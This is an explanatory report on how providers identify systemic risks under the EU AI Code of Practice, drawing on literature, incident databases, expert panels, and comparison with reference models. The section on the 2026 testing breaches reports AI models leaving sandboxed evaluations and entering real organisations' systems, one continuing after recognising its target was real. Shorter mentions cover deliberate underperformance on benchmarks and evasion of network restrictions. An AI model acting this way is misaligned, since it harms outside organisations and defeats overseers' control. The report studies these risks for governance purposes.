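Replaying conversations with an earlier model misses risks that come from new uses. People ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the last one, especially if it comes with new tools.

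## Literature, incident records, forecasts and consultation

Testers who replay old conversations see only the uses people have already found for a model. To learn about other risks, a provider can use model-independent information, such as academic research, records of past accidents and specialists' predictions.

Measure 3.1 of the European Commission's text lists eight ways to gather it:

1. Web searches, including the techniques investigators use to analyse public material.
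2. Literature reviews.
3. Market analyses, for example of what other companies' models can do.
4. Reviews of training data.
5. Reviews of past incidents and incident databases.
6. Forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power or energy use.
7. Expert interviews or panels.
8. Interviews, surveys and community consultations with lay people, for example on how models affect vulnerable groups.

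These are examples, so a signatory can leave some out as long as the breadth and depth of its search suit the risk. It must then use what it gathers in designing its model tests and in its risk modelling. For instance, it could turn a published case of a chatbot encouraging an eating disorder into a test for its next model.

### From a literature search to a list of risks

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review of the large-scale risks that academics associate with AI. In a systematic review, researchers state their search terms and selection rules so that others can check the search. The paper uses the Act's definition of systemic risk and was published in November 2024, while the Code was still in draft.

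Their search paired a term for the technology, such as "general purpose AI", with a term for the scale of harm, such as "catastrophic risk" or "societal impact". They tried a loose version, which accepted the words "systemic" and "risk" separately, and a strict version, which required the whole phrase. In samples of up to 200 results from each of three databases, about 13% of results from the loose version were relevant, compared with 25% from the strict version, so they chose the strict version.

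The literature search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents. They kept 86 after a closer check, noted the risks and causes each discussed, and grouped these risks and causes into 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

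Most of these correspond to a specified risk or to an example in Appendix 1.1 of the Code, but "Governance", the failure of regulation and oversight to keep up with AI, does not. "Irreversible change" covers lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and human relationships. The Code treats irreversibility as a characteristic of other risks, so a provider working only from the Code's examples could overlook a slow change in how people relate to one another. Uuk and colleagues write that systemic risks often resemble climate change more than sudden events, which is a useful corrective to company frameworks built around single disasters.

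Teams can also use the 50 sources of risk to find new candidate risks. One source is "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many organisations rely on the same model that its failures become widespread. This is the mechanism behind the faulty software updates in the coding-agent example above, so a team that started from this source might have found that risk without a hazard analysis.

The review covered only English-language documents in three databases and excluded blogs and websites, where AI companies and safety researchers publish much of their work. Many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. Uuk and colleagues read the documents quickly for this first version and chose not to judge whether any of the risks were plausible.

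A strict search for terms such as "societal harm" or "systemic risk" finds risks that somebody has already called large. It would miss a psychiatrist's article that describes patients with delusions after months of chatbot use but never uses those terms. To find such risks, a provider also has to search by type of harm, in the journals of medicine, law, education and other fields where people might first notice the harm.

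#### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A provider can start from the public database described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and classifications. The researchers found these lists through a systematic search, by asking people who had written the documents already included, and by following citations in both directions. Each entry includes a quotation and page number, so a user can check it against the original.

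The repository classifies its entries in two ways, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The first is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The second is by domain, with seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains. To build these classifications, the researchers started with existing ones that fitted well, placed each risk in them, and changed the categories whenever a risk didn't fit.

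The best reason to use the repository is that the individual lists are incomplete. An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which included 65 lists, found that the average list covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 19. A provider that used one published framework as its checklist would probably start without two-thirds of the subdomains.

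The repository has gaps too. In that version, only 5% of the documents discussed risks from interactions between AI agents, and 3% discussed the welfare of AI systems. Only 13% of the entries concerned harm before deployment, although the Act also covers risks from a model's development. This last gap is significant because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

Slattery and colleagues point out that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one, so the database's 1,725 entries cover far fewer than 1,725 distinct risks. The number of entries in a subdomain also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Toxic content accounts for 8% of entries, perhaps because authors divide it into many kinds.

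Subdomains such as "multi-agent risks" are usually too general to go straight onto a provider's list. This one includes collusion. If thousands of shops use pricing agents built on one model, the agents might learn to keep prices high without any shop asking for it. That risk is specific enough to be a candidate, and testers can simulate it. A small team might need a few days to go through all 24 subdomains in this way, and the AI Office could see from the team's notes which subjects the provider had considered.

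### What incident databases record

Incident databases record harms that people have reported, so they are better evidence than the literature that a harm can happen and how. Many of the harms described in the literature have not yet been observed.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies largely on submissions. Anyone can submit a published report of harm involving AI, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that instead uses software to find relevant news articles. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI could plausibly have done so.

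In 2025 Slattery and colleagues reported that the AI Incident Database held over 3,000 cases, including some in which AI nearly caused harm. That figure may count several press reports of the same event as separate cases.

The AI Incident Tracker from the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies reported incidents by risk domain, cause, type and severity of harm, the people affected and the alleged developer, among other things. A provider can use these classifications to look for patterns, such as a harm that occurs with several developers' models and is therefore unlikely to come from one company's mistake.

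Researchers have also built lists of risks from incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added two such lists. Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI and sorted them by what harm occurred, how it came about and who suffered it. MITRE, an American research organisation, analysed 135 incidents involving chatbots. The advantage of such lists is that every category rests on at least one real case, but they can't include anything unprecedented.

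#### What the press does not report

Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor depend mainly on published reports, and journalists don't cover all harms equally.

Incident records rarely include near misses. If a bank clerk stops an AI agent from sending a large payment to the wrong account, nobody loses money and the bank has no reason to publicise the error. Yet providers could learn almost as much about the agent from that error as from a completed payment.

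Many harms are also private. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and a job applicant whom a biased program rejected may never find out why. A harm in a country with few technology reporters, or in a language that the editors and software handle poorly, is less likely to be recorded than the same harm in the United States.

Uneven press coverage can greatly distort the figures in a database built from press reports. Suppose one kind of harm occurs 10,000 times a year and the press reports one case in 1,000, while another occurs 100 times and the press reports half. The database will contain 10 cases of the first and 50 of the second, so the second will look five times as common even though it occurs one hundredth as often. A sudden rise in cases can likewise mean either that more people are being hurt or that more reporters are interested.

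Unrepresentative cases are less of a problem for identifying risks than for estimating their probability, because one well-documented case is enough to put a risk on the initial list. However, a lack of recorded cases doesn't rule a risk out. For example, a provider that finds no record of AI helping someone make a biological weapon can't conclude that AI is unable to do so.

Measure 9.1 of the Code widens the search for serious incidents involving signatories' own models. Signatories must review police reports, social media and research papers as well as the press and incident databases. Police reports could reveal frauds that no newspaper covered.

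In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics called for incident reporting and for learning from failures and near misses. Aviation has long benefited from reports of near misses, but companies will only supply such reports to a recipient they trust. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what signatories report to the AI Office under the Code, so this information won't automatically reach the public databases or other providers.

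### Forecasts and the precautionary principle

Incident databases always lag behind the technology. The Code addresses this in its recital on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is not a reason to ignore it. Signatories recognise that they should take into account "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" when they identify systemic risks.

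Adoption is the simpler case. Suppose 10 million people use a model, the number doubles every six months, and one user in 100,000 suffers a serious psychological crisis because of it. That is 100 people today. If the trend continues for 18 months, there will be 80 million users and 800 such people, even if the model hasn't changed. A provider that follows the recital has to consider this a public health problem, which it might miss if it looked only at present use.

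Research trends are harder to extrapolate. A model that completes three of the ten steps of a cyberattack may have a successor that completes all ten. But Commitment 2 concerns the risks of the model under assessment, so a provider could reasonably argue that the successor's risks belong in the successor's assessment. That argument does not hold where progress elsewhere changes what the present model can do, such as better software for running it as an agent.

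The recital doesn't specify how far ahead to look, but other parts of the Code give some indication. When a signatory reviews its Framework, it must consider how it expects people to use its models over the next 12 months, and its Model Report must describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months. A year would therefore be a defensible minimum for forecasting adoption, though it is too short for harms that build up slowly.

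#### Estimating when the next tier will come

Measure 1.1 contains a firmer duty to forecast. For each systemic risk with capability tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made jointly with other providers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and use its best efforts to gather relevant information after release.

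Suppose the next tier for cyber offence is a model that can break into a well-defended company without human help. A provider might estimate a 25% chance of having such a model by the middle of 2027, 60% by the end of that year and 85% by the end of 2028. The second half of 2027 is therefore the most likely half-year for it to arrive. If the provider waits until the start of that period to consider what such a model would make possible, there is a 25% chance that it will already have one.

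This duty applies only to risks the provider has already listed, so it can reveal an entirely new one only indirectly. A team that has to describe the next model's hacking abilities may notice that the same abilities would also help with, for example, sabotaging the company's own research.

#### When a forecast is too low

For a provider looking for risks, forecasts that underestimate model capabilities are a greater concern than forecasts that overestimate them. For example, the median expert might expect the best model to solve 15% of the problems in a hard programming test next year, and a model might then solve 30%.

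A provider that had planned its own tests around the 15% forecast would have started looking for the consequences too late. But one such miss wouldn't show that experts always underestimate progress, and some experts expected more than the median. A high score in a programming test also doesn't make a model dangerous.

The Code allows for forecasting errors when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The safety margin under Measure 4.1 must take account of uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code has no equivalent requirement at the identification stage, but the same reasoning applies. Since a candidate risk needs only to be possible, the provider should consider what would happen if progress were as fast as the more aggressive forecasters expect, and keep the median forecast for planning.

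### Asking experts

Forecasting a benchmark score is fairly simple because everyone will eventually know the answer. For questions such as whether AI will concentrate power, a provider has to rely more on judgment, and it can improve on its own judgment by consulting a panel.

The Delphi method is a structured way of doing this. Experts answer the same questions separately, read an anonymized summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They can learn from each other without deferring to the most famous expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

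The experts assessed the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, but apart from one general question, each person rated only the subjects they knew. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. They did this once assuming that organisations carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

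They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With pragmatic efforts, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changed, and each one's share of entries in the 2025 version of the repository.

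| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of repository entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 1% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3% |

The experts considered competitive dynamics, in which developers racing each other are under pressure to release unsafe systems, one of the worst risks, but the topic barely appeared in the literature. A provider that ranked candidate risks by how often they appear in the literature would put this one near the bottom.

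The study also bears on the two disputed candidates discussed earlier. It gives some support to listing concentration of power, which nearly a quarter of the experts chose as one of their three greatest concerns. However, the category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so this result doesn't show how worried they were about a small group using automated research to escape control. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not fully capture some of what worried people.

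#### How far to trust the panel

I would not read the percentages as measured frequencies, and neither do Saeri and colleagues.

The figures are averages of personal beliefs, and a small change in the scale's wording could move a risk above or below 10%. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and 79% of the whole panel came from Europe or North America. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

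For finding new risks, the study's fixed list of 24 categories is a greater limitation than any of these. The experts could rank the categories and explain their reasons, but the study wasn't designed to identify new ones. A provider that wants new candidates should first ask its panel an open question, such as which large harms the company would regret missing, and only then show the list.

### Asking the people affected

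The experts in the Delphi study judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Members of the public took no part as such and appeared only as a category for the experts to rate.

Lay people can supply facts that experts lack. A carer may know that a man with dementia believes his chatbot is his late wife, and a benefits claimant may know that an official no longer reads appeals because a program summarises them. They do not need to judge whether the risk is systemic, because that is the provider's job, so it is better to ask what has changed in their lives than whether they are worried about AI. The Delphi results can help a provider choose whom to approach. Experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, for instance, so nurses and patients would be a sensible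 place to start.

A general survey is a poor way to find rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 63% chance of including anyone who has suffered it, and that person must also recognise the harm and be willing to mention it. Recruiting through patient groups, schools or advice centres makes the provider much more likely to hear of such a case, but the results can't show how common the harm is. Consultation before release is also limited because people can describe only the models they have used.

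### Weighing sources that conflict or repeat one another

Sources that mention the same risk may not be independent. Slattery and Uuk both worked on the 2024 taxonomy and the MIT repository, and Slattery and Saeri also ran the Delphi study, which took its categories from the repository. Power concentration appears in all three, but these are not three independent findings. The Delphi experts' ratings do add a new judgment of how severe power concentration would be.

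Sources can also seem to disagree when they measure different things. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the figures from their own Delphi panel. But one of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million. Some of the disagreement is probably real, because specialists and superforecasters tend to judge extreme outcomes differently.

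A search that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how likely the source was to record the harm. If a provider thinks there is a probability *p* that a harm is already occurring, and a database would contain it with probability *d*, then finding nothing lowers the probability to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Starting from 30%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 4% if the database had a 90% chance of containing the harm, but only to 29% if it had a 5% chance. Press-based databases may be close to the 90% case for fatal crashes of self-driving cars and to the 5% case for private dependence on a chatbot.

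A workable rule for the first list is to trace each claim to its original evidence and count that evidence once. The provider also checks that conflicting sources use the same definition of harm and cover the same period, and gives little weight to a harm's absence from a source that would probably have missed it anyway. If at least one credible source still supports the risk, the provider keeps it on the list, noting who disagrees and why, until applying the Code's test for systemic risk.

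## Comparing a model with similar models

A new model has no incident record, but a similar model may have been in use for a year. Under the Code, a provider can draw on the older model in two ways. It can treat a problem found there as a *warning* that the new model may share it, and add it to the list of candidate risks. It can also claim an *exemption* from parts of the assessment, on the grounds that the new model is no more dangerous than one whose risks count as acceptable. The Code sensibly requires much less evidence for a warning, since a mistaken exemption can leave a danger undiscovered and a false warning only takes up some staff time.

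### What counts as similar

According to the glossary in the European Commission's text, a provider can assume from public or private information that another model is similar to its own, without proving it. The other model may be too weak to fall under the systemic-risk duties. The Code doesn't specify how close the two models' capabilities, propensities and affordances must be for the models to count as "materially similar".

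The Code gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, even another company's, as an example of something that can undermine a provider's case for accepting its own model's risks. If that happens, the provider must update its Model Report and may also have to review its whole Framework.

This gives a provider a reason to judge its model different from a rival's after an accident, but very similar to an accepted model when it wants an exemption. The glossary limits the second practice by counting safe reference models (the accepted models that providers use for comparison) as similar models. A provider that claims an exemption for model B by comparing it with model A therefore can't easily dismiss an incident involving A.

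It is harder to say whether an unreleased model counts as a similar model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", a released OpenAI model. OpenAI (2026) had earlier described the internal model as a prototype that it never intended to release. A literal reader could argue that other providers need not treat it as a similar model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research before release.

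That would be a poor reason to ignore the breach. Under the recitals, signatories should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and a provider can consider the same facts as model-independent information. Comparable scale is also a weak sign of similarity, since two models of the same size can behave very differently after different training.

### How findings travel between companies

System cards are the easiest source of information about similar models. A competitor could learn from Anthropic's card for Opus 5 that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions to finish a user's task, and then test its own agents for the same behavior. But each company decides what to test and what to publish. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that providers typically decide internally which benchmarks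 to use and how to combine the scores.

Providers put their most detailed description of a problem in the confidential Model Report, so the description may never reach a competitor whose model has the same problem unless the AI Office passes on a warning.

Market analysis partly fills the gap. A provider can buy access to its competitors' models and test every model on the same tasks under the same conditions, whereas figures from different system cards rarely come from matched tests. However, the provider can test only the released versions with their safeguards in place, so market analysis would not have revealed what OpenAI's prototype was doing.

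Companies can also agree to tell each other what they find. Under the Code's recital on cooperation, working together "may involve" agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk, as long as signatories protect sensitive information and comply with EU law, including competition rules that restrict what rivals may tell each other. The recital doesn't require anyone to sign such an agreement. A useful agreement could cover the kind of failure, the conditions in which it appeared and how other companies can search their own records for it, without disclosing trade secrets or details that might help an attacker.

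The same recital recommends sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure to save money. Shared infrastructure can also cause the same fault at several companies, as happened in 2026.

### The breaches during testing in 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet.

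Anthropic responded by searching its own test records for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The runs involved test environments from Irregular, which evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

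| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models carried out the attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a separate incident involving OpenAI's models |
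| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses the incident in Irregular's tests |
| 5 August | Meta discloses that one of its models entered an outside company's systems |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May |

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own records after another company's disclosure. OpenAI and Meta each learned from Irregular about their incidents in its tests, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

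The dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, that the review exposed the fault in Irregular's environment, and that Irregular then warned its other customers. Those customers included OpenAI, which heard about a second breach eight days after announcing the first. Most of this required no sharing agreement, only a public disclosure, a company willing to check whether it had the same problem, and a common supplier.

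#### Why a specific warning helps

The three incidents at Anthropic came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. Staff found the incidents within a day because they knew what to look for. Anthropic could not have relied on the affected organisations to find the incidents, since the two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

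It also helped that Anthropic interpreted the warning broadly and asked whether a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. A search limited to escapes like OpenAI's would have found nothing, because OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used an open connection. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) also distinguishes the Hugging Face breach from the cases in Irregular's tests. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

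Earlier warnings might have helped competitors more, but competitors can't learn from a near miss that the developer overlooked. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had exploited security flaws and left their test environments before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company missed or failed to act on several of these warning signs.

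Google's case became public seven weeks after Anthropic's, and only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said it had no need to announce it because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It had made sure that the three companies knew. Google's explanation is a reasonable answer to whether Gemini was out of control, but other developers would still have benefited from knowing that a model had entered real systems before it stopped.

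Press reports are also a poor substitute for a company's own account. ETV Bharat reported that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop, but Anthropic's account says that one of its three models did. A provider that relied on the article would have misjudged which models were most similar to its own.

#### One fault or four

Irregular has said that all the cases in its tests were the same issue, which suggests that the four companies' earlier announcements were not independent findings, though they could easily be read that way. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers and not evidence of what models can do, as four developers losing control of four models would be. She dates the tests to May, but Anthropic's earliest incidents were in April.

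Constantin is right that the open connection counts as one piece of evidence, however many companies report it. But models from four developers then entered real systems when they had the chance, so one company's training is unlikely to explain the tendency. A provider that had never used Irregular could reasonably add "agents that mistake real systems for part of an exercise" as a candidate risk. An agent could make the same mistake after release, when customers use it to test their own networks.

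### What carries over and what doesn't

Finding a behaviour in one model shows that it is possible in models of that kind. The finding is much weaker evidence of how often another model will behave that way, even one from the same provider.

Anthropic's three models all had an open connection and a task that involved breaking into a system, but they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The tasks and the evidence available to each model differed.

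A newer model can also behave worse than the one before it. Suppose an older model attacks systems outside an exercise in 6% of test runs, and its successor does so in 30% of runs under the same conditions. A provider that assumed the two would behave alike would identify the risk but badly underestimate it. A small test of the older model might not reveal the risk at all. The chance that the behaviour never appears in 20 independent runs is about 29% for the older model, compared with less than 0.1% for the newer one.

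As a practical rule for identifying risks, if a similar model has shown a harmful behaviour, the provider lists that behaviour and tests the new model for it. The new model needs its own test even if similar models have not shown the behaviour. However, Appendix 2 of the Code allows some favourable findings about similar models to apply to the new model, under conditions.

### When an accepted model can serve as a reference

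Under Appendix 2, the provider first establishes that an existing model is a "safe reference model" and then shows that the new one is "similarly safe or safer". The provider makes both judgments separately for each systemic risk. For example, a model with concerning hacking abilities might be a suitable reference for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

A safe reference model has to meet three criteria:

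1. **History.** Either the model was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. **Visibility.** The provider knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the provider's own models, and for others if the provider has everything it would need to assess them in full, including the parameters.
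3. **No contrary evidence.** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The visibility criterion largely limits providers to comparisons with their own models. A competitor's closed model will rarely qualify, since few companies let rivals see their models' parameters. A model that anyone can download is more likely to qualify, but a provider can't tell from the parameters alone what data the developer used or how the developer tested the model.

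#### Models from before the Code

Older models can meet the history criterion even if nobody has assessed them under the Code. Some of them, such as OpenAI's o3, do not have to comply with the Act until August 2027, so in principle a company could use one as its standard of safety before then.

There is a practical case for the clause. Without it, there would have been no reference models when the Code came out, and a provider of a modest model would have had to assess it as thoroughly as a frontier model. Millions of people have also used some of the older models for more than a year, so serious problems have had time to appear. The clause matters most to providers well behind the frontier, because a leading model of late 2026 will probably score higher than one from mid-2025. The Code's drafters feared that the compute threshold would catch these same providers unnecessarily.

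The third criterion acts as the safeguard by ruling out an old model if there is good reason to think it dangerous, but it doesn't require the provider to look for reasons. An old model with few users may have a clean record only because few people have tested it. A careful provider would search incident records and published research on the old model, run current tests on it and keep the results. The provider could then show the AI Office why it found no contrary evidence.

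#### Showing that the new model is no more dangerous

The new model must also meet three criteria, each of them for the particular risk:

1. **Scenarios.** After carrying out risk identification, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could materialise.
2. **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks of both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially increase the risk.
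3. **Known differences.** No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards would foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

The provider must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

Under the scenario criterion, the provider must still compile and filter candidate risks and write scenarios for the new model before comparing it with a reference model. This is necessary because two models can have identical scores and very different uses. For example, the older model might answer questions in a chat window, while the new one, no more capable, will release software updates for thousands of companies. The new use creates a different route to damaging critical infrastructure, so the new model should fail the first criterion for the exemption.

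The third criterion does not mention affordances, so a provider that treated the criteria as a checklist could overlook a new connection to the internet, which is what made the breaches of 2026 possible. The provider should still notice the connection when it considers the scenarios and "other reasonable grounds", but only if somebody thinks about how the model's surroundings have changed. Under the glossary, these comparisons concern a single version of each model, so a result for a version with strict safeguards is little evidence about another version without them.

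#### What the exemption removes

| Duty that no longer applies | Required scope of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Having independent external evaluators test the model in the full assessment (Appendix 3.5) | The risk in question |
| Giving external evaluators free access after release (Measure 3.5) | The same risk |
| Updating the Model Report for a leading model every six months (Measure 7.6) | Every systemic risk the provider identified |
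| Publishing a summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Not specified |
| Publishing a summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | All the signatory's models |

The provider still has to run its own evaluations, monitor the model, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report before release. Under Measure 7.3, the provider must justify in the report the claim that each set of criteria is met. If something undermines the case for accepting the risks, the provider must update the report without waiting for a six-month deadline.

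Most of these exemptions reduce outside scrutiny. This may matter little for a well-understood risk in a weaker model. But an external evaluator testing for cyber offence may notice other problems, and a published summary lets other companies find out whether they have the same problem. The exemption from six-monthly updates also gives providers another reason to list fewer systemic risks, because they need a successful comparison for each one to qualify.

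#### When the reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months either to find another suitable reference or to do everything it had skipped, including the missing parts of the full assessment.

Six months seems reasonable if the problem is specific to the old model, but it is a long time if researchers have found a dangerous ability that the new model probably shares. In that case the six months should not delay action, because the discovery would itself be evidence of risk from the new model. The provider would have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time and could proceed only if the risks were still acceptable.

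The Code doesn't expressly say whether a model exempted from parts of the assessment can later serve as a reference for another. It probably shouldn't, because a reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the Code, and Appendix 2 treats the skipped parts as parts of that assessment. Otherwise small differences could add up. If five successive models were each two points more capable than the last, the fifth would be ten points above the model that was fully assessed.

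### How many tasks it takes to show that two models are equal

The benchmark criterion sounds simple, but scores vary by chance. Suppose the reference model solves 62% of 200 tasks and the new model solves 65% of another 200 from the same pool. The difference is 3 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.094,

or about 9 points. The new model could be 6 points worse than the reference or 12 points better.

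A test this small would miss quite a large difference between the models, so a provider could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" without having shown that they are equivalent. If that result were enough for an exemption, a provider could improve its chance of getting one by running a smaller test.

To show equivalence, the provider has to decide beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The Code requires a "negligible" margin but gives no number. Take 2 points as an example. If both models score 62% on separate samples of *n* tasks, the provider can say with 95% one-sided confidence that the new model is at most 2 points better once

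1.645 × √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / *n*) ≤ 0.02.

This gives *n* ≈ 3,200 tasks for each model, sixteen times as many as in the example.

Even that assumes the measured scores are equal. Two equally capable models will usually score slightly differently by chance, and about half the time the new one will score higher and fail the test. To have an 80% chance of passing when the models are equally capable, the provider needs about 7,300 tasks per model.

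#### Using the same tasks

The provider needs far fewer tasks if both models attempt the same ones. If each model gets a separate sample, one may happen to get easier tasks, and the calculation has to allow for that. When the tasks are shared, the difference between the models' scores depends only on the tasks that one model solves and the other fails.

If the models score equally overall but disagree on a proportion *d* of the tasks, the number of tasks required is about 1.645² × *d* / 0.02².

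| Proportion of tasks that only one model solves | Shared tasks needed to rule out a 2-point advantage |
|---|---|
| 47%, as if the results were unrelated | 3,200 |
| 20% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 680 |
| 5% | 340 |

Versions of the same model often succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the lower rows may be realistic for them. Suppose both models in the original example attempt the same 200 tasks, the new one solves 13 that the reference fails, and the reference solves 7 that the new one fails. The difference is still 3 points, but the margin of error falls from about 9 points to about 4, so the new model's true advantage could still be 7 points.

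A provider can also find risks by reading the tasks that only one of the models solved. For example, most of the 13 tasks that only the new model solved may involve the same new skill, which the overall score would not show. These calculations, like the earlier ones for repeated trials, assume that the tasks are independent.

#### Several benchmarks and weak tests

Appendix 2 requires *all* the relevant scores to be no higher than the reference's. If the two models were equally able, the new one would have only about a one in a thousand chance of meeting this requirement on ten independent benchmarks, so almost no model would qualify without the margin for error. Because every score counts, a provider may also be tempted to report only the benchmarks that turned out well, so it should choose them before seeing any results.

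Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and in this comparison it can also lead to an exemption. The same can happen if the new model deliberately underperforms, or if the reference model scored well only because its training data contained the answers. The provider should therefore put at least as much effort into eliciting the new model's abilities as the reference model's, and should retest the reference model rather than copy its published scores. The Code's glossary lists adequate sample sizes, statistical power and keeping test data out of training among the ways to show that results are sound.

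### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark with thousands of tasks won't help if those tasks measure the wrong thing. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They checked the model's classifications against human experts' labels for a sample of 597 questions.

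On average, 61.6% of the six benchmarks' relevant questions covered the tendency to hallucinate, 31.2% covered unreliable performance, and about 7% covered everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, although these abilities are central to the specified risk of loss of control. Two models could therefore get the same scores on every benchmark and differ greatly in each of these abilities.

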